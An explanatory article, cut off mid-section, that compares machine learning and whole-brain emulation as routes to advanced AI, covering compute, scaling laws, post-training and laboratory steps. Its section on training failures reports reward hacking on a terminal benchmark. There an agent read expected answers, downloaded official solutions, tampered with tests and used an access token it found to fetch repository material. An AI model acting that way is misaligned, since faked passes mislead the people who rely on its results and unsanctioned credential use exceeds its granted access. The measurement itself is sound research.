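# Machine learning and whole-brain emulation as routes to advanced AI: what each needs and who could build it

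## The two routes and what would count as success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Two of the proposed ways to build AGI have very little in common as engineering projects. Machine learning adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model performs well on data or tasks, without copying any particular brain. In whole-brain emulation, researchers measure the structure and activity of a biological brain, then build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

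Machine learning produced today's large language models. Their developers take a network of simple mathematical units, have it predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the largest models of late 2025 at around a trillion parameters. No one has finished an emulation of any animal's brain. According to Schons, no existing brain model, even of a worm with 300 neurons, has all the components he thinks an emulation needs.

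### Neurons, synapses and brain sizes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own, in most animals as short electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. People who train AI models mostly count the total FLOP used in training (the training compute), while people who build brain models mostly count the FLOP/s needed to keep pace with the living brain. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron takes one to ten million operations per second.

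| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 10,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | roughly 300 billion (extrapolated) |
| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 260 to 520 trillion (extrapolated) |

The fly figures come from one female. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reconstructed all of her brain's neurons from electron microscope images. They estimated that the tissue contains around 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million join two of the reconstructed neurons. Only about half of the worm's 300 neurons are in its head, and the rest are spread through its body, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field.

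The synapse totals for the mouse and the human could easily be off by a factor of two or more. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses. That is around 4,400 per neuron, and multiplying by 70 million gives about 300 billion. This is probably too high, since many neurons outside the cortex have far fewer inputs. For the human, Schons describes an average of 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too low, which implies 3,000 to 6,000. (The storage estimate in *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is right only if the average counts both incoming and outgoing synapses.)

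Even the figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on five female brains, and its data give 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The uncertainty matters little for comparing the two routes, because the highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of about 1.6, while each step in the table, from worm to fly to mouse to human, multiplies the neuron count by between 460 and 1,200.

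### Simulation and emulation

A model can match what a brain does without working the way the brain works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking its internal causal dynamics. The term "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator runs a program written for another machine by reproducing that machine's low-level functions.

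They also give a stricter version. Let a system $S$ have an internal state $x(t)$ that changes with its inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, and let it produce outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system $T$, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates $S$ if it starts close to the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates $S$ if, in addition, $F = f$ up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the internal dynamics match, so choosing an output rule $G$ that reproduces the outputs is not enough for emulation.

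Taken literally, this definition probably rules out emulating a brain. A copy of a chaotic system diverges from the original if its starting state is even slightly off, and a network of only three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains work despite being noisy, so a looser definition could accept an emulation whose errors stay below the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would follow a course the original brain could have taken, though not necessarily the one it took.

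Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistics of the text well enough to copy the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. They differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state, so a great many different brains are compatible with the same text.

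Emulation depends on the "chosen level of detail", and there may be no workable level to choose. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have what they call scale separation, meaning that at some scale between atoms and the whole brain, finer events matter only through their summary effects. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how the light grows and decays without following single atoms, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation is infeasible if brains also lack it. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their report, most participants put the right level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside neurons.

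Zanichelli and colleagues add a minimum standard called a minimal brain emulation. They grade a model on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of its wiring, its range of cell types and its plasticity (the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns). They count a model that misses the minimum as a simulation, however good its outputs look, and one that meets it as a candidate emulation whose faithfulness still has to be measured separately. They also reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the target brain's neurons.

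Neuron count alone is weak evidence of a successful emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but Schons points out that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells.

### The five inputs

Both routes consume expertise, algorithms, data, hardware and capital, in very different forms.

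| Input | Machine learning | Whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Engineers and researchers design, train and test large models on computer clusters. | Neuroscientists, microscopists, tissue chemists and modellers work on one long pipeline. |
| Algorithms | Network designs and training methods turn data and compute into ability. | Tracing software finds neurons in images, and equations describe how neurons and synapses behave. |
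| Data | Developers gather text, images, code and practice tasks, much of which people had already made for other purposes. | Laboratories produce brain images at synaptic resolution and recordings of living neurons. |
| Hardware | AI chips train the model and then run it. | Microscopes and recording devices collect the measurements, and computers with a lot of fast memory run the model. |
| Capital | Investors pay for chips, power and staff and expect products to earn the money back. | Research funders, for the most part, pay for instruments, tissue work and staff. |

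The largest difference between the two routes is in data, though the data row doesn't make this clear. Schons considers data the central obstacle to emulation. A 1980s computer chip could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has, but there is still no good worm model because researchers lack the measurements to set its parameters.

### Where the comparison comes from

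Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on emulation in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap the following year. They split the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. They argued that builders need very little understanding of the whole system. A complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment would be enough, even if nobody could explain why the arrangement produces intelligence. They acknowledged that builders need some understanding, if only to know which data to collect. Machine learning is similar in this respect, since developers routinely train models whose inner workings they understand poorly.

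They also said in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI research had no clear measure of how far it was from success. That contrast is weaker now. AI developers score their systems on large sets of tasks, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems of emulation.

Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, was blunter in an interview with MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety). He said the 2007 text was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure and skipped system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown component behaves. His complaint still applies, since Zanichelli and colleagues list the step from structure to function as unsolved.

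Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then weighed emulation against other paths to machine intelligence, largely with an eye to safety. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, built on the book and sorted the field into three paths, each with the technologies it requires:

- De novo AGI, in which programmers devise the algorithms from the ground up. It requires AI research and computing hardware.
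- Neuromorphic AGI, in which they borrow certain key features of the human brain and fill in the rest by other means. It requires neuroscience and computing hardware.
- Whole-brain emulation, in which they scan the brain of a particular person and run the resulting model. It requires neuroscience, more computing hardware than neuromorphic AGI and, in Eth's view, nanoscale probes that can observe chemistry inside living brains. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that automated microscopy of dead tissue, combined with laboratory experiments, could do without them.

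Current machine learning belongs with de novo AGI. Its networks take the loose idea of a neuron from biology, but Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. The boundary with neuromorphic AGI is blurry, since a language model that included a detailed copy of one brain circuit would be partly neuromorphic.

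The middle category, neuromorphic AGI, became prominent because of a worry that work on emulation would help people build it. Eth reports that Bostrom considered it the most dangerous of the three, because its messy design would make it hard to align with human values and it would lack an emulated person's compassion. Funding emulation for the sake of safety might therefore speed up the most dangerous option. Bostrom also leaned towards getting de novo AGI first. He expected it to overtake emulations eventually, so starting with emulations would mean two risky transitions instead of one. Eth disagrees, arguing that fast-thinking emulations of capable and ethical people would manage the later transition better than biological humans could. Such spillover from emulation research also affects any estimate of inputs, because neuroscience that falls short of an emulation may still help people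 building AI by other means.

### Three finish lines

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine success criteria, from a mere parts list of the brain up to the survival of the original person. Discussions of the two routes tend to run three targets together:

- AGI, a system that does general intellectual work. The test is performance alone.
- A generic human emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of humans but represents nobody in particular.
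- A personal emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and which keeps most of that person's memories and skills.

A trained model can reach AGI without either kind of emulation. It would qualify if it did most intellectual work as well as people do. No part of it would have to correspond to a neuron, and its developers would not need a brain scan.

Emulation doesn't guarantee AGI either. A faithful emulation of a fly would be a scientific success, but it would do no intellectual work. A generic human emulation should be able to learn as humans do, but it might start without any education and need years of experience to become useful. An emulation of a particular person would already have that person's education. A human emulation might also run slowly, as the Fudan model did at 1/120th of biological speed.

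Authors differ on which of these they mean by emulation. Eth requires an emulation to be of a particular person, and places a simulated generic brain somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many organisms, and his cost and time estimates are for generic emulations. In the MIRI interview, the interviewer used a third criterion, that an emulation can fill a human social role, to set aside consciousness and personal identity. In the limiting case, the test is whether outsiders who know the person can tell the emulation's replies from the original's. The drawback is that a language model trained on a rich enough record of someone's life might pass for a while without emulating anything.

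The inputs needed, especially the data, depend on the target. Building AGI by machine learning requires no brain data, no microscopes and few neuroscientists. A generic human emulation needs a human-scale wiring diagram and reliable rules for inferring how neurons behave from their structure. Researchers can work out those rules in small animals, and they can fill gaps in one specimen's data with measurements from another.

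For a personal emulation, the details behind the person's memories and skills can't be averaged in this way. They have to come from one brain, and losing tissue during cutting may mean losing part of the person. Mapping a brain at synaptic resolution destroys it, so its activity has to be recorded before death. The scan may also have to capture more detail per cell. Some participants in the 2007 workshop thought that a model would reproduce the properties of an individual brain only if it included ion channels and membrane states as well as spikes. Each additional person would also need a new scan, whereas one generic emulation could be copied.

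## Building a capable system by machine learning, step by step

Developers build a large language model in five steps. They gather and filter text, choose a network design and size, pre-train the network to predict the next token, post-train it on example answers and on tasks with checkable results, and decide how much computation to spend on each answer. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about these steps, so outsiders learn about them mainly from open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

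Two families of open models are especially useful here. The Chinese company DeepSeek published long technical reports on its models V3 and V4. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released more for K2-Horizon, a set of six models, including the training data, logs, code and intermediate versions.

### Gathering and filtering the data

Most of the raw text comes from web crawls. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's K2 Team removed duplicates and personal information, then used three small classifiers to score 7.75 billion web documents containing 6.75 trillion tokens. Each document's highest score determined its quality tier, so a good text could still reach a high tier if two classifiers misjudged it. About 15% of the tokens were in the top tier.

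Developers then decide how much synthetic text to add, meaning text written by software, usually another language model. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic. Synthetic text can supply material that is scarce on the web, such as worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, but it easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. To prevent this, the K2 Team varied the prompts along many independent attributes and checked the results with a compression program, since repetitive text compresses better. DeepSeek's engineers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of their web data to reduce the risk that a model degrades by training on machine output.

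The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic text. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of valid tokens, and that discarding every faulty solution would make the data less diverse. This reasoning seems right for isolated errors, but it is less convincing for errors the generating model makes consistently, because those would recur across many documents.

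Developers also have to choose the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. The K2 Team trained small models on several mixes and extrapolated their test scores to larger sizes. The mix that did best at 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion, because mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly and then stop helping, while web text continues to help as models grow. The predicted gap between best and worst was only about two points, though, and the team got larger gains from new and diverse data. Some developers change the mix during training. In *Motif 3* (2026), the pool grew from 19 datasets to 57 over a run of 12.5 trillion tokens, and the proportions shifted continuously. This lets a team use data that becomes ready late, but makes it harder to tell which change helped.

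### Choosing the architecture and size

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

The main choice is between a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward part into many small networks and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that picks 16 of 896 experts and so uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

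The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes, which is the reason to use a mixture of experts. The K2 Team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion on the same data. Late in pre-training, the sparse model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than the dense one on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), although it used about one-seventh as many parameters per token.

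The drawback is memory, since the computer has to store all the experts even though most are idle at any moment. The K2 Team kept its models for phones and personal computers dense. The router can also send too many tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek's engineers handled this in V3 by giving each expert a routing bias. After each training step, they lowered the bias slightly if the expert was overloaded and raised it if the expert was underused.

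Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 stores earlier tokens in compressed form and keeps only the most recent 128 in full. At a million tokens, V4's larger version does 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and uses 10% as much memory for stored context.

A new model can start with parameters from an older model instead of random ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters that took a selection of them from its predecessor. Presumably this saves some relearning, but it also limits how much the new design can differ from the old one. Solar Open 2 kept its predecessor's number of layers, width and vocabulary.

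### Pre-training

At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss would be zero if the network always gave the right token a probability of 1. The largest K2-Horizon model finished pre-training with a loss of about 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of 38% for the right token.

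In each training step, the network processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps with 34 million tokens in each, or 15.1 trillion in total.

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make the run unstable. Trying many values at full size is too expensive, so the K2 Team tried them on small models, found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, and used this rule to guide its choices for large ones.

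DeepSeek's engineers held V4's learning rate steady for most of the run and lowered it to a tenth of that value near the end. The K2 Team kept the rate at its peak throughout pre-training for all but its smallest model, and then averaged the last few saved copies of the parameters, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate. A constant rate lets developers extend a run without having planned its length in advance, but the K2 Team suspects that it also let instability persist late into training.

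Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which has the same objective but uses more carefully chosen data. The K2 Team mid-trained its larger models on about 1.9 trillion tokens. It lengthened the texts from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000 and added records of agents at work. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a computer terminal.

### How much computation a run takes

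A simple rule gives the training compute $C$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Running the network forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture of experts, $N$ counts only the active parameters. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, so it underestimates the computation needed for very long texts.

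DeepSeek-V3 is a good historical example because DeepSeek published all the numbers. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens,

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. That is $9.6 \times 10^9$ seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia rates them at nearly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. V3 used mixed precision and relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic. The average is about 35% of the 16-bit rating or 17% of the 8-bit rating. Both are plausible for a large cluster, so the two published figures are consistent. On DeepSeek's 2,048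 chips, the run would have taken about 55 days.

The often-quoted $5.576 million cost of V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours (pre-training plus the later stages) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, data work and the price of buying a cluster. It is a fair estimate of what a team that already knew the method would spend to repeat the final run, but developing the method must have cost considerably more.

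DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in a larger version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, according to SemiAnalysis. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about three times V3's. At V3's speed per chip, that would take about 7.9 million H800-hours. Moonshot AI's earlier model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), and the largest K2-Horizon model used less compute than V4-Pro.

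| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
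| K2-Horizon (largest) | 24 billion | 375 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The last two columns are calculations from the developers' figures and cover pre-training only.

### Scaling laws

Before paying for a large run, developers want to know what it will achieve. They train many small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it. These curves are called scaling laws. A widely used form, which researchers at Google DeepMind (then DeepMind) fitted in 2022, is

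$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. Both exponents are roughly 0.3, so ten times as much data only about halves the data term. Loss therefore falls steadily as models and datasets grow, but each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters and data.

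With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the formula and minimising the loss gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If the two exponents are about equal, the number of parameters and the number of tokens should both grow with the square root of the compute. The DeepMind researchers found the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter.

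Every model in the table above is far beyond that ratio, though the comparison is rough because the DeepMind result was for dense models. The likely reason is that the calculation minimises the loss for a given training budget and leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text uses less compute for each answer.

The law predicts loss well as long as the recipe stays the same. The K2 Team trained four models of different sizes on the same 22 trillion tokens, scaling their settings together, and divided each model's loss by its final value. The four curves then nearly coincided throughout training, although the division only guarantees that they meet at the end. A better recipe shifts the law's whole curve. Moonshot AI claims that its changes to design, training and data made Kimi K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2.

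The law is much less useful for predicting particular abilities, because a single loss figure doesn't show how much each one will change. V4-Pro used about four times as much training compute as V4-Flash, in largely the same setup. The pre-trained model's score rose from 30.1 to 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, but only from 86.9 to 87.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V4-Pro scored 59.2, below the 63.9 of the smaller V3.2.

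A model's abilities can also change without a similar change in its loss. During mid-training of the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters, scores on MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) dropped by about 28 and 15 points at one checkpoint, with no matching jump in the loss, and recovered by the next checkpoint. Developers can extrapolate averages over many benchmarks, as the K2 Team did when choosing its data mix, but this adds a second fitted relationship with its own errors.

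### Post-training

A pre-trained model continues text, so its developers still have to train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers and records of completed tasks, using the same next-token loss as in pre-training. People originally wrote most of the examples, but other models now generate many of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization for both V3 and V4. In its basic form, the model writes $G$ answers to the same question, which receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage

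$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If every answer to a question gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs tasks the model solves only some of the time.

Fine-tuning works well for teaching behaviour that a model would rarely try by itself, while reinforcement learning can take the model beyond its examples. The K2 Team measured both on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The largest model passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning in other domains, and 70.2% after the final fine-tuning. One problem was that the model often sent interrupt commands repeatedly when the terminal stalled. Reinforcement learning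 barely changed how often it got into these loops, but they almost disappeared once fine-tuning included examples of agents that waited. Those examples used the same terminal interface as the test, however, so part of the last gain came from familiarity with the interface.

#### How reinforcement learning has changed the recipe

Post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, less than 0.2%. Some of V3's reasoning ability came from imitating a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which specialised in long chains of reasoning. OpenAI, and then DeepSeek, showed with such models that reinforcement learning could teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

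Developers have since reorganised post-training around this. DeepSeek's engineers trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work. They fine-tuned each version, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialists in environments where a program could act on the results, such as isolated computers, search engines and simulated users.

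Developers then have to combine the specialists back into one model. The K2 Team merged the specialists' parameters directly, which took minutes and kept most of each one's gains. DeepSeek's engineers used distillation, in which the combined model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialists. They argue that this avoids the losses that often come from merging parameters, but it requires running all the specialists during training. Moonshot AI instead put Kimi K2 through a joint stage of reinforcement learning.

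Scoring is harder than merging. A program can easily and consistently check a numerical answer or run tests on code, but it can't judge an essay. Developers traditionally had people rate answers, then trained a separate model to predict the ratings. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers had the model itself judge answers against written criteria, and trained it to answer and to judge at the same time. They report robust scores with few human ratings. The obvious risk is that a model's blind spots would affect both its answers and its scores.

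Reinforcement learning has also changed the earlier stages of training. Nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon pre-training corpus is worked problems with explicit reasoning, on the hypothesis that a model already trained on many ways of reasoning gains more from later training.

### Choosing how much to compute per answer

After training, developers can still improve a model's answers, at a higher cost, by letting it write more reasoning first. DeepSeek's V4 has three reasoning settings: none, high and maximum. Its engineers trained them with different length penalties and text limits, and the maximum setting adds an instruction to be as thorough as possible. Kimi (2026) launched K3 with maximum effort as the default and promised lower settings later.

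Longer reasoning helps most when the model can work the answer out. With more time for reasoning, the smaller V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on knowledge, as one would expect, since reasoning doesn't supply a missing fact. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists output prices of $3.48 per million tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for V4-Flash, so the same money buys about twelve times as much output from Flash.

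Generating an answer takes about two operations per active parameter per token, since the parameters no longer change. An answer of 10,000 tokens from V4-Pro therefore takes about $10^{15}$ FLOP, and ten billion such answers would use as much computation as its pre-training.

### How training goes wrong

#### Unstable runs

The most visible failure is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. Engineers usually respond by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. The K2 Team's software checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run automatically if the loss stayed too high. In 40 cases, the largest model's run had to restart from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. The largest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the run.

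Restarting doesn't always work. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and repeatedly spiked again at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got it past that point, but new spikes appeared later. The run then restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before restarting from a slightly earlier step got it through. The gradient norm, a measure of how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, gave a clear warning only in the last ten steps before a spike.

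DeepSeek's engineers also found that rollbacks didn't permanently stop the spikes in V4's training. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert networks, which the router seemed to make worse. They capped those values, and after a spike they temporarily had the router choose experts using slightly older parameters. Both measures worked, although the engineers say they don't fully understand why. These problems aren't inevitable, since DeepSeek reports no rollbacks for V3, and Moonshot AI reports no spikes for Kimi K2, which it trained with a method designed to prevent them.

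Reinforcement learning can fail in less visible ways. The smallest K2-Horizon model lost the variety in its answers during mathematics training, so the team alternated mathematics with programming. DeepSeek's engineers point out that if a hardware fault interrupts a batch of answers and the software restarts the unfinished ones from scratch, short answers are more likely to survive, and the model gradually learns to write shorter answers. They avoided this by saving every token as the model wrote it.

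#### Test questions in the training data

People post benchmark questions and answers on the web, so a crawl for training data can pick them up. The model may then score well by remembering the answers. Developers can't detect this from the training loss. The usual evidence is that the model scores lower on newly written questions of similar difficulty, or can complete a test question from its first few words.

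Developers search their data for passages that match the tests and remove them. When a public mathematics dataset had a designated training portion, the K2 Team also used only that portion. Searching for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Test material can also enter through synthetic data, because the model that generates it may have been trained on the test.

The team released the K2-Horizon data, so anyone can search it for leaks. Outsiders can't check V4's data this way, so they have to take more on trust when they read its scores. DeepSeek describes its pre-training data in a model card as public information from the internet and licensed data from third parties, and The Decoder points out that the V4 paper names no specific datasets.

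#### Satisfying the scorer instead of the task

A model can also pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The K2 Team looked for it in its largest model's 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Of these attempts, 500 had passed. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each passing attempt alongside the task and a reference solution. It flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%, and counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

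In eight of the flagged attempts, the agent read the expected answer in the task's setup files. In four it downloaded the benchmark's official solution, and in two it made the tests pass by tampering with a program or exploiting a flaw in a test script. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. It accidentally destroyed the file it needed, found an access token on the machine, located the task in a public code repository and used the material there to finish the recovery.

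The 4.8% is a rough estimate because a language model judged the attempts and could have missed cases or raised false alarms. The flagged attempts were concentrated in 10 of the 89 tasks, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how carefully people build the tests. The same behaviour would do more damage during training than in a test, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. The reward would keep rising, and developers would notice the problem only by reading what the model had done or by scoring it using a measure it hadn't been trained on.

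## Building a brain emulation, step by step

Most of the work of building an emulation takes place in laboratories. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, then preserve its brain with chemicals, image the tissue in extremely thin layers and trace each neuron through the images. Next, they choose equations for the neurons, set the parameters, add rules for learning and connect the model to a simulated body.

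Mistakes are harder to undo in brain emulation than in machine learning, where developers can return to a saved checkpoint. Once a brain has been chemically preserved, the team can no longer record its activity, and once it has been cut up, they can no longer prepare it differently. If the modellers find that the team should have measured something else, they usually need another brain.

### Recording activity in living animals

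An ideal recording would show every spike of every neuron while the animal behaved normally. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded single spikes from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once, so researchers have to choose what to give up.

- Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron when it fires. A microscope can film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, at roughly 6 to 10 frames per second. The glow of even a fast version takes about 40 milliseconds to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.
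- Voltage imaging uses dyes or proteins that respond directly to the voltage across the cell's membrane, so it can show single spikes and the smaller changes between them. The signal is weak and needs strong light, which damages the cells, and most sessions last only minutes.
- Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond and can stay in place for months. They pick up only the hundreds or few thousand neurons closest to them, and they damage tissue on the way in.

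Both kinds of imaging are also limited in depth, because brain tissue scatters light. The best microscopes can image about 1 to 1.3 millimetres into a living brain, which covers much of a larval zebrafish's brain but leaves out most of a mouse's. For larger brains, Schons expects that modellers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative.

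Researchers also choose between recording neural activity and intervening in it. If two neurons always fire together, researchers can't tell from a recording alone whether one drives the other or a third drives both. With optogenetics, they can test this by making chosen neurons sensitive to light, switching them on or off and seeing which others respond, though this takes more work per neuron. A model fitted only to passive recordings may predict ordinary activity well but fail when an experimenter silences one cell.

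All these methods mainly measure electrical activity. Neurons also respond to slower chemical signals, including hundreds of neuropeptides (small signalling proteins). Zanichelli and colleagues count working sensors for only about 12 to 15 such substances. A model can therefore be wrong about things like hunger or sleep even if its builders recorded every spike.

### Fixing the brain

Researchers pump fixative through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it, which holds the tissue in place, and then remove the brain. They can use the animal they recorded from or a different one. Using the same animal gives the structure and activity of the same neurons, the best data for learning how the two are related, but a failure at any later step also wastes the recording. Schons describes a project in which researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons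 in a larval zebrafish and then scan the same fish's brain.

A large brain has to be cut into slabs before further treatment, because chemicals soak in slowly and microscopes hold only small samples. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick work reliably, but cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger. Damage at this stage shows up much later, when a neuron runs to the edge of one slab and has no clear continuation in the next.

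### Slicing for electron microscopy

A typical synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) are only about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, researchers need images in which each point covers about 10 to 20 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes can separate much finer details once the tissue has been stained with a heavy metal such as osmium.

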